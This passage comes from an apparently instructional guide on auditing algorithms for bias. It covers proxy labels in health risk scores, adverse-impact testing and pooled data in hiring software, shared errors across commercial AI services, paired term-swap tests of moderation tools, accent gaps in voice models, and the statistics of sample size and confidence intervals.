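Even a perfectly accurate reference can measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this in commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much patients' care would cost.

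Costs are convenient to predict because health systems already record them, and sicker people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

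This software could have passed an ordinary accuracy audit because, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to care and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other sees doctors less often and will cost $7,000. The software predicts both costs without error and offers help to anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, so only the first patient gets help. Making the predictions more accurate would not help the second patient.

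*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this label bias and suggests asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. An auditor can't answer that from the scores and costs alone. Obermeyer and colleagues needed separate evidence of how ill the patients were, such as signs of uncontrolled disease.

The study covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the bias may be different elsewhere. But the same mechanism can arise wherever a recorded outcome depends on how people have treated a group as well as on what its members need or can do.

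Choosing another target can help, but every target needs the same scrutiny. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares three candidates: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The number of conditions is closer to illness than total costs are, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. An auditor who used diagnoses as the reference could therefore underestimate the needs of people with poor access to care. Blood tests or examinations of a random sample of patients would be a better check, because they don't depend on who has already seen a doctor.

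## Breaking results down by employer and job

A company that sells hiring software may screen applicants for a hundred or more employers, each filling several jobs. An auditor with all the records must decide which to combine. Combining them all gives a large sample and a single figure, but that figure can hide the software's bias against a group in some jobs if it favours the same group in others.

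### The four-fifths rule

Hiring audits rarely report false negative rates, because nobody finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. They compare selection rates instead. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of "adverse impact".

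A low ratio can be a matter of luck when few people apply, so auditors add a significance test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *n*₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, *s*₂ and *n*₂ are those for the group of interest, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If a tool had the same underlying selection rate for both groups, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time. A job shows adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96.

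That result can start an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the job requires the selection method. The rule's official status is also uncertain. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, planned to rescind parts of the guidelines.

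When most people pass, the ratio can hide a large gap in rejection rates. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but the tool rejects the second group five times as often as the first.

### Two jobs added together

In this invented example, one provider's software screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
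|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 400 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.91 |
| Both jobs | 170 of 500 (34%) | 238 of 500 (47.6%) | 0.71 |

Job A shows adverse impact against Black applicants, with a ratio of 0.60 and a *z* of about 2.4. At Job B, Black applicants do slightly better than white applicants, but the difference could easily be chance (*z* is about 0.9). When the two jobs are pooled, Black applicants appear strongly favoured, and the audit would report adverse impact against white applicants, with a ratio of 0.71 and a *z* of about 4.4.

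Most of the difference in pooled rates comes from which job people applied for. Four-fifths of the Black applicants applied for Job B, which selects a larger share of each group. If Job B had selected half of each group, the pooled rates would still be 34% for white applicants and 43.6% for Black applicants. The higher pooled rate doesn't help the Black applicants to Job A. If the software had selected them at the same rate as the white applicants to that job, 12 more would have passed.

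An audit may need to split results by job as well as by employer, because a hospital whose software recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still show equal overall selection rates for men and women.

### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this problem in the records of pymetrics, a hiring software provider. They had data on 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

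Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its own database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend". On average, 42% of applications fall below that threshold, and a recruiter is unlikely to look at them because there are about 2,400 applications per position.

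| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions compared | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same after correction for multiple tests | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The pooled rates pass the rule easily, since 52.5% divided by 58.3% is 0.90. When the positions are tested separately, 136 of the 772 show adverse impact against Black applicants. Some of these will be false positives, because hundreds of tests produce a few by chance, and 82 remain after a correction for multiple testing. The percentages leave out about half of the 1,746 positions, mostly because the researchers required at least 30 applicants with a recorded race.

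The 82 positions make up 10.6% of those compared, but they received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. This may be partly because a gap is more likely to reach statistical significance at a position with many applicants. For Asian applicants, 14.7% of applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. Both figures are shares of applications, although Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, presents them as shares of applicants. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

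Many of the applicants to these positions passed, so not every application was a lost opportunity. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have passed if, at each of these positions, their group had passed at the same rate as the position's most selected racial group. This total is a useful measure of harm because a surplus at one job can't cancel a shortfall at another.

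Pooling similar jobs hid adverse impact almost as much as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction and 8 after it. Grouping applicants by both race and sex also changed the results. Black women and Black men had similar pooled selection rates, 53% and 52%, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, probably in part because dividing people into smaller groups pushes the highest and lowest rates further apart.

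### Why a tested model can still fail

Applicants don't give their name or race in the games, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in a *Q&A* interview (Smith, 2026) that behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. One game measures risk-taking with balloons that players pump up or pop, and people who have lived in poverty may play it more cautiously. Bana also suspected that the employees used as examples of success are not very diverse. The researchers have no causal evidence for either explanation. Another possible explanation is that applicants for a particular job differ from the people on whom pymetrics tested the model.

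The provider's own researchers had earlier published a more favourable analysis of 60 models. They calculated an impact ratio for each model but reported averages. The average ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Because 0.8 was only 1.3 standard deviations below the average, some of the models probably failed the rule, which a customer could not have known from the average alone.

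Harver, which now owns pymetrics, has also published a summary of an audit for New York City's law on hiring tools. *Summary of Bias Audit Results* describes men, women and ethnic groups as having "nearly equal chances of advancing". Pooled figures could support that description even if individual jobs failed, and the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the new findings.

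The study deserves more trust than an audit that a provider commissions, because pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research. It could only ask for confidential company information to be removed during a 30-day review.

The data have three weaknesses. They end in 2022, so they can't show how current models behave. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and some positions may not have been subject to the American rule. Most seriously, race is missing for 60% of applicants, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm. They very likely did undercount the people affected, but the true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than reported, because employers who refuse to collect the data may differ from those who allow it.

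### The same people, rejected repeatedly

A separate result for every job still doesn't show whether the same people are rejected for all of them. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two candidates, so its false negative rate is 20% whether or not the others reject the same two. If all three reject the same two, those candidates have no company to choose from, but if no candidate is rejected more than once, everyone has at least two.

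In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one position.

To judge whether these rates were high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what they would be if the decisions were independent. An applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere would then be the product of the rejection rates of the positions they applied to. For example, if every position rejected half its applicants, 6% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, as would 0.1% of people who applied to ten. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and averaged the result over the applicants. For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere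 than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

Even employers that don't share software will often reject the same people, because some applicants are better qualified than others. The researchers compare the pymetrics data with an experiment by the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, rejections by every employer were about as common as they would be if employers' decisions were statistically independent. But Kline and colleagues had made the applications equally attractive, so there were few strong or weak candidates for employers to agree about. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the extra rejection in the pymetrics data comes from employers sharing a provider.

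The way the software works is better evidence that sharing plays some part. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company. An applicant scored by the same model at two companies gets the same score twice, though this happened to very few applicants. More often, different models scored an applicant using the same stored results.

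The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Everyone got at least 52 recommendations. Since nobody applies for 495 kinds of work, a more realistic simulation had people apply to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

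### When every service makes the same mistake

Different providers can fail on the same cases too. Toups and colleagues used an existing collection of results from nine commercial services, three for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. On one set of 2,000 voice recordings, Microsoft's service was wrong 22% of the time, IBM's 26% and Google's 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. On all eleven datasets, shared errors were more common than they would have been if the services' errors were independent.

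Upgrades did little to fix the errors that services shared. Over the three years that the collection covers, inputs that both rival services also got wrong made up 27% of the errors that an improving service could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. In one year, Amazon's text service corrected 303 errors on a set of reviews, none of them on a review that both rivals had also got wrong. An integrator who switches provider because of complaints from a few users may therefore find that the new service fails the same people. Switching would have helped with the invented text described earlier, though, because only Whisper produced it.

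If an input has the wrong label, three services that got it right will all appear to have failed, so an auditor should check the labels of shared failures first. An auditor also needs several recordings from each speaker to find people whom every service fails, because services that all get one recording wrong may handle the same speaker's next sentence perfectly.

People, like software, can fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues found that, on photographs of skin conditions, dermatologists were right or wrong together even more often than computer models were. But the dermatologists' tendency to agree was about the same for all skin tones, while the models' was stronger for darker skin. So if one model misdiagnosed a patient with darker skin, trying another would be less likely to help than it would for a patient with lighter skin.

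### Recommendations and jobs

The pymetrics records end with the recommendation, so they don't show whom employers interviewed or hired. Some employers may have ignored the recommendation or combined it with other tests. The records also don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done well. Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do.

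An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's public employment agency, comes closer to following people through the whole process. To match registered jobseekers with vacancies, an analyst at the agency turns each vacancy into filters and keywords and enters them into a search platform from the company TalentClue. The platform returns a list of profiles, the analyst makes a shortlist, and the employer decides whom to hire. The audit, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022.

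Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men reached the shortlist, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.76. Women did as well as men in the lowest-paid jobs and in part-time work, so a pooled figure would understate the gap in jobs with higher pay or longer hours.

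The evidence for near-equality in hiring is also weaker than it looks, because the agency doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions after it sends them a shortlist. Pooling the years also hides that the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell by half.

This evidence doesn't show whether TalentClue's software caused the gap, which could come from the platform's ranking, the analysts' choices, differences between the candidates, or some mixture. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do. The agency can't see how the platform ranks people or whom a search left out, and Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' skills or experience. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the analysts' choices, the agency would need to keep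 the filters used in each search and the full list of profiles returned. An auditor could then compare that list with the eligible candidates and with the analyst's shortlist.

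## Testing pairs that differ only in group membership

A gap between groups in a dataset doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a newspaper finds that its moderation service wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about Muslims and 10% of harmless comments about Christians. The service may be reacting to the word "Muslim". But readers may quote abuse more often when they write about Muslims, which makes those comments harder to judge. Or the annotators may have labeled more insults about Muslims as harmless, in which case the service was right to flag them. A paired test rules out the last two explanations by comparing the service's results on sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

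### How a paired test works

1. The auditor takes a sentence that names a group, such as "Being Muslim is fun".
2. The auditor makes a copy that names a comparison group and changes nothing else: "Being Christian is fun".
3. The auditor sends both to the same version of the service and subtracts one score from the other.
4. The auditor repeats this for many sentences and averages the differences:

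mean difference = [(*b*₁ − *g*₁) + (*b*₂ − *g*₂) + … + (*b*ₙ − *g*ₙ)] / *n*

Here *g*₁ is the score of the first sentence about the group under test, *b*₁ is the score of its copy about the comparison group, and *n* is the number of pairs. If the service scores hate, a negative result means naming the group under test raises the score. The auditor only needs to know that both versions deserve the same score, not whether they are hateful. Since the two sentences are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the swapped term.

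The table shows how one sentence scored in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, averaged over the five moderation services.

| "Being … is fun" | Score | Comparison term | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
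| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |

"Black" and "LGBTQIA+" have the same score, but only "LGBTQIA+" appears to be subject to bias, because it is compared with "straight", which scores lower than "white". An auditor should therefore publish the raw scores as well as the differences.

### 34 terms in two kinds of text

For their second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues listed 34 terms for the eight groups in their audit and gave each a counterpart, such as "men" for "women". They made 25,738 pairs from short template sentences written by the Jigsaw researchers who had proposed pinned AUC. Half of these sentences were hateful. They made another 9,190 pairs from real posts in HateXplain.

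The pairs are less varied than these totals suggest. The template set repeats the same 1,514 sentences for each term, so 25,738 pairs cover only 17 of the 34 terms. Nine of those 17 are LGBTQIA+ terms, and none concerns disability. In the HateXplain set, 45% of the pairs are about Muslims, but only about 120 of those posts are harmless rather than hateful. Just 45 pairs are about Latino people and 31 are about disabled people.

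LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores the most on every service and in both kinds of text. The mean difference was −0.24 for "gay", compared with −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.24 would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5.

Terms for women and Black people raised scores slightly. Terms for Asian people had little negative effect, and those for Latino people mostly scored lower than their "white" counterparts. A lower score can let abuse through, so it isn't necessarily an advantage. The audit's group comparisons suggest that the services, especially Microsoft's, tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

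Amazon's service showed the strongest bias of the five, against Muslim and Jewish terms, but the effect disappeared in hateful text. Differences were generally smaller in hateful text because the rest of the sentence already brings the score close to its maximum. An auditor who swapped terms only in hateful sentences could easily miss the bias. OpenAI's service looked the least biased across groups and datasets.

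Google's pinned AUC for text about Muslims was between 42% and 57% on three datasets, yet the swaps showed no large bias against Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives. But "Islam" is one of their 34 terms, so this could explain only the results on the templates, which don't contain the word. Google's service may also react to the comparison term. In the audit's third experiment, "Christians" was among the five words that contributed most to its false positives on HateXplain. If "Muslims" and "Christians" both raise the score, subtracting one score from the other hides the increase.

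The average difference can also be near zero when individual pairs differ widely in both directions, and Google's differences varied more than those of other services. It helps to count the pairs in which only one version crosses the threshold, and to record which version it is.

### When a swap changes the meaning

The test is valid only if both sentences deserve the same score. One HateXplain post repeats the conspiracy theory that Jews run the government. With "Christians" in place of "Jews", it reads more like a complaint about religion in politics, so a good service should give it a lower score. Another post complains that Muslims are harming Christians, and replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" makes it a complaint that Christians are harming Christians.

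Some pairs on the list are poor matches in any sentence. "Trans" becomes "straight", although many trans people are straight. "Arabic" becomes "Christian", which replaces a language with a religion. "Straight" also has meanings unrelated to sexuality, which may lower its score and exaggerate its difference from "gay".

Hartmann and colleagues limited the problem by using mostly short, explicit sentences and reporting harmless and hateful text separately. The results for harmless templates are the most trustworthy, though researchers who work for Perspective's provider wrote those templates, which may have given Perspective an advantage. For real posts, someone should read a sample of the pairs and discard those whose meaning has changed.

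Even a perfect set of swaps measures only how a service responds to a group's name. It can't show whether the service misses abuse that never names its target, or whether it flags the dialect that members of a group write in. It also doesn't explain why the service reacts to a name. Hartmann and colleagues infer that most training sentences containing "gay" were labeled hateful, which is plausible, but their test can't confirm it.

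### Finding the words behind an error

A paired test covers only the terms the auditor thought to swap. Hartmann and colleagues used Shapley values in their third experiment to find out which other words affected the score. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the words in a sentence and the winnings are the score.

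In an invented example, a service scores the post "gay dads" 0.4. The score is 0.5 when a placeholder hides "dads", 0.1 when it hides "gay", and 0.1 when it hides both. If the auditor starts with both words hidden and reveals "gay" first, "gay" adds 0.4 and "dads" then subtracts 0.1. If the auditor reveals "dads" first, "dads" adds nothing and "gay" then adds 0.3. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so "gay" gets 0.35 and "dads" gets −0.05. These values sum to 0.3, the difference between the score of the full post and the score with both words hidden.

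The calculation uses only scores, so black-box access is enough. But a post of 20 words has more than a million combinations of visible and hidden words, so software estimates the values from far fewer combinations. To save queries, the researchers analysed only the services' errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen.

In harmless sentences that the services flagged, group names often raised the score most. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 were identity terms. In hateful sentences that the services missed, positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. The lists of top-contributing words also contain some noise, such as "are" in Perspective's top five on ToxiGen, probably because Perspective made only about 47 false positives there.

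Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives, and sorted them by type. The table shows the main types as a percentage of each service's errors.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Describes a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
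| Slur used without hate | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Speech against hate | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Coder unsure or disagreed with the label | 13 | 20 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| **False negatives** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 24 |
| Unfamiliar name for the group | 15 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Coder unsure or disagreed with the label | 25 | 29 | 19 | 30 | 23 |

Neutral mentions and descriptions make up more than half of Google's false positives. Perspective rarely flagged neutral mentions but more often flagged slurs used without hate. The coders were unsure about the case or disagreed with its label in 11% to 30% of each service's errors. Some of these were probably correct decisions about mislabelled text, a problem that paired tests avoid.

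To check their coding, both researchers independently coded a tenth of the sample and calculated Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives. Hartmann and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though the usual scale classes 0.59 as moderate. The calculation leaves out cases that one coder marked as unsure. The two researchers divided 70% of the sample between them, so only one person coded each of those errors. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

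Shapley values divide one score among the words in a sentence. They don't show how the service learned to react to a word, and they rely on sentences with missing words, which real users rarely write. Because the researchers looked only at errors, they can't tell how often the same words helped a service reach the right verdict. The hand-coding isn't independent evidence, since the coders used the Shapley values to choose a category. But the swaps are separate evidence, and they also show that identity terms, especially "gay", raise the scores of harmless sentences.

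### The same words in different voices

A paired test of speech changes the voice but keeps the words the same. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI models that assess interviews and tests. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers. All of them read the same script, so better answers can't explain the gap. Whether the gap is an error depends on what the score should measure. An accent shouldn't affect a score for the content of an interview answer, but an English test may have reason to assess pronunciation.

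Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, used synthetic voices to control more of the differences between speakers. They had Google's speech software read 120 sentences in 24 voices combining two genders, three age bands and four accents. They played the sentences in four speaking styles to two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, and asked a comprehension question about each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

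| Accent | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

The gap in accuracy between the accents each model handled best and worst was 5.7 points for OpenAI's model and 4.8 for Google's. Both models gave wrong answers almost twice as often for Mandarin-accented voices as for American ones. The gaps between age bands were 3.2 and 2.5 points. In recognising speaking style, such as cheerful or sad, the models were 6.2 and 5.1 points more accurate for female voices.

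To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly reassigned the voices to groups at random. They kept each voice's 480 recordings together so that one unclear voice wouldn't count as 480 separate pieces of evidence about an accent. Fewer than one in a thousand random groupings produced gaps as large as the real ones.

They also measured how much a model's reply changed when only the voice changed. They first subtracted the ordinary variation between replies to two recordings of the same sentence in the same voice. Changing the voice altered the reply about a fifth as much as changing the sentence did (23% for OpenAI and 19% for Google). The wrong answers are better evidence of harm than this result, which doesn't show that anyone got a worse reply, since the measure includes the pitch, loudness and speed of the model's own voice.

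How an auditor compares the replies can also affect the result. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found no significant difference between accents in 2,880 separate ratings of helpfulness. In head-to-head comparisons, replies to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But when an AI judge picked the best and worst from groups of replies, the accents' results were too close to distinguish. Together, these results are weak evidence of a gap between accents.

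Other details of the test can affect accuracy more than the speaker's accent does. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), one model was 1.25 points more accurate for American women's voices than for Indian women's. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. An auditor should use the same answer order for both voices in a pair and repeat the test with other orders.

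### Can synthetic voices replace real speakers?

The accent gap also appeared in OpenAI's model, so it can't come only from Google's model handling Google's own voices differently. But if the speech software makes Mandarin-accented English less clear than real speakers do, both models will perform worse on it, and the software will cause part of the gap. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this, and they replaced the 3.1% of recordings in which a transcription check got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed the least clear recordings, but it may also have made some accents easier to recognise than they are in real life, which would understate the gap.

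They also compared their synthetic voices with 60 hours of real conversation. Ten speech encoders, the components that turn sound into numbers, ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of speech (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order). That supports using synthetic voices to compare models, but they didn't run this check on the two closed models, so the direction of the accent gap is more certain than its exact size.

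Two people reading the same script can differ in microphone, pace and pitch as well as accent, so their recordings aren't a perfect pair. Testing a second set of speakers can show whether a result depends on the first. *VIBE* (2026) tested models on two collections of recorded speech and found that the models' rankings by accent bias were similar in both (a rank correlation of 0.76), although one collection had only 24 speakers. The size of the bias depended heavily on the task. In the smaller collection, it was about four times as large when models gave advice as when they reviewed candidates.

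People who have an accent should help check synthetic speech in that accent. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners' ratings of synthetic speech depended on whether they shared the speaker's accent. The researchers suspect that speech software trained mainly on American English sounds most natural to Americans. An American listener might therefore approve a synthetic Nigerian accent that a Nigerian would find unconvincing.

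An integrator can use synthetic voices as an inexpensive way to find out which accents need attention. It should record some real users with those accents before relying on the size of a measured gap.

### Looking for gaps in the training data

Providers often blame an accuracy gap on a shortage of training examples from one group. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but they can sometimes find signs of a shortage by querying the model. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) relies on the fact that many models do better on cases close to their training examples. So a model trained on few examples of women should behave differently on women's cases than a similar model trained on equal numbers of women and men.

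The auditor trains a comparison model on balanced data and sends test cases to both this model and the audited one. A small classifier then learns to tell the two models apart by their accuracy. If the classifier does much better on one group's cases than on the other's, the audited model's training data probably had too few people from one group. Models trained on balanced data also differ by chance, so the auditor first runs the procedure using only balanced models. The researchers set their threshold so that 10% of balanced models would raise a false alarm.

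When one group was missing from the training data, the method had an AUC of 80% to 100% in laboratory tests. When the group made up 20% of the data instead of half, the method caught only about 40% of cases. When the group made up 40%, the method did no better than guessing.

One model in these tests learned to predict income from data on men only. It was right for 79.0% of men and 78.7% of women, so comparing accuracy would have given almost no sign that women were missing from the training data, but the method detected this with an AUC of 99%. In one face dataset, though, comparing accuracy detected missing groups better than the method did. Juarez and colleagues conclude that under-representation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an accuracy gap. An integrator therefore can't assume that a provider can close a gap just by collecting more data.

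The auditor has to know roughly how the provider trained its model and have suitable data to train a similar one. That was possible for these small models but is hardly realistic for Google's or OpenAI's moderation service. The method also tests only for a shortage of examples from a group and assumes that the examples are otherwise typical. It is not designed to detect a case where the moderation services were trained on plenty of sentences containing "gay" but most of those sentences were labeled hateful. An auditor would need to see the training data to find that out.

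## Sample size, query budgets and statistical certainty

An audit measures each gap on a limited number of examples, and a different set of examples would have given a somewhat different gap. An auditor can estimate how much the gap would vary between sets, and so judge whether it is more than chance.

### An interval for a gap

The standard error of a difference between two error rates shows how much the difference typically varies from one sample to the next:

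standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of examples used to calculate them. A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured gap to 1.96 above it. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

Suppose a moderation service misses 20% of the hateful posts about one group and 30% of those about another. With 100 hateful posts per group, the gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of 6.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 22 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. Quadrupling the sample to 400 posts per group halves the width of the interval, which would then run from 4 to 16 points if the miss rates stayed the same.

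Only hateful comments count towards a miss rate. On a site where 5% of the comments about each group are hateful, an auditor would have to label about 8,000 random comments per group to find 400 hateful ones.

Auditors do better to choose the sample size before the test, because a sample that is too small can miss a real gap. If the true miss rates are 20% and 30%, an audit with 100 hateful posts per group will find a significant gap less than 40% of the time. About 290 posts per group would raise that chance, called statistical power, to 80%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) covers several error measures and groups of unequal size. When groups are unequal, the smaller one limits the precision of the result. With only 100 posts about the group with the 30% miss rate, the margin of error on the gap stays at 9 points or more,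 however many posts about the other group the auditor adds.

### Small groups and repeated speakers

Dividing a sample into combined groups quickly leaves few photographs in each. This hypothetical audit of face analysis starts with 400 photographs per ethnic group and splits them evenly at each step. The error rates are 20% and 30% in every row.

| Groups compared | Photographs in each | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
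|---|---|---|
| Two ethnic groups | 400 | 4 to 16 |
| Women in those groups | 200 | 2 to 18 |
| Women in one of three age bands | 67 | −5 to 25 |
| The same women, in poor light only | 33 | −11 to 31 |

The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a service makes no errors on 20 photographs from one group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a service with a true error rate of 14% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes Bayesian intervals for small combined groups. These start from a range of plausible error rates and update it with the data, so the interval is still wide after 20 correct answers.

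Many recordings from a few speakers can make a result look far more certain than it is. If a service struggles with one person's voice, it will probably struggle with most of that person's recordings, so each new one adds little information. A common approximation for the number of independent recordings that a sample is worth is:

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the total number of recordings, *m* is the number per speaker, and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in two recordings of the same speaker. With 20 recordings from each of 20 speakers and a correlation of 0.3, the 400 recordings give about as much precision as 60 independent ones. Adding thousands more from the same 20 people would not raise that number above 67, so the auditor should look for new speakers instead.

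NPL's test of the police face-matching software seems to have allowed for the correlation between searches of the same volunteer. It ran an average of about ten searches per volunteer when the volunteer was not in the database. If that average holds for the 60 Black women, treating their searches as independent would give their 9.9% false positive rate a standard error of about 1.2 points. NPL reported a standard error of 2.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%.

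An auditor can get a suitable confidence interval by resampling whole speakers. A program draws speakers at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap between groups from all of their recordings. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Even this method is unreliable with only four speakers per group, as in the Washington State comparison of accents.

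### Testing many groups at once

An audit of five services on four datasets with eight groups can involve 160 tests, one for each combination of service, dataset and group. If no service treated any group differently, about eight of the tests would still show a significant gap at the 5% level. Hartmann and colleagues published group figures for 110 of these combinations in their moderation audit. Each 95% interval in their word-swap experiment applies to a single comparison, so a reader who scans all of them for the worst case should expect some false alarms.

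Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no true gap.

Holm's method then works down the list:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests.
2. If it is no larger than that limit, count the gap as significant, and compare the next p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests that remain.
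3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Neither that gap nor any later one counts.

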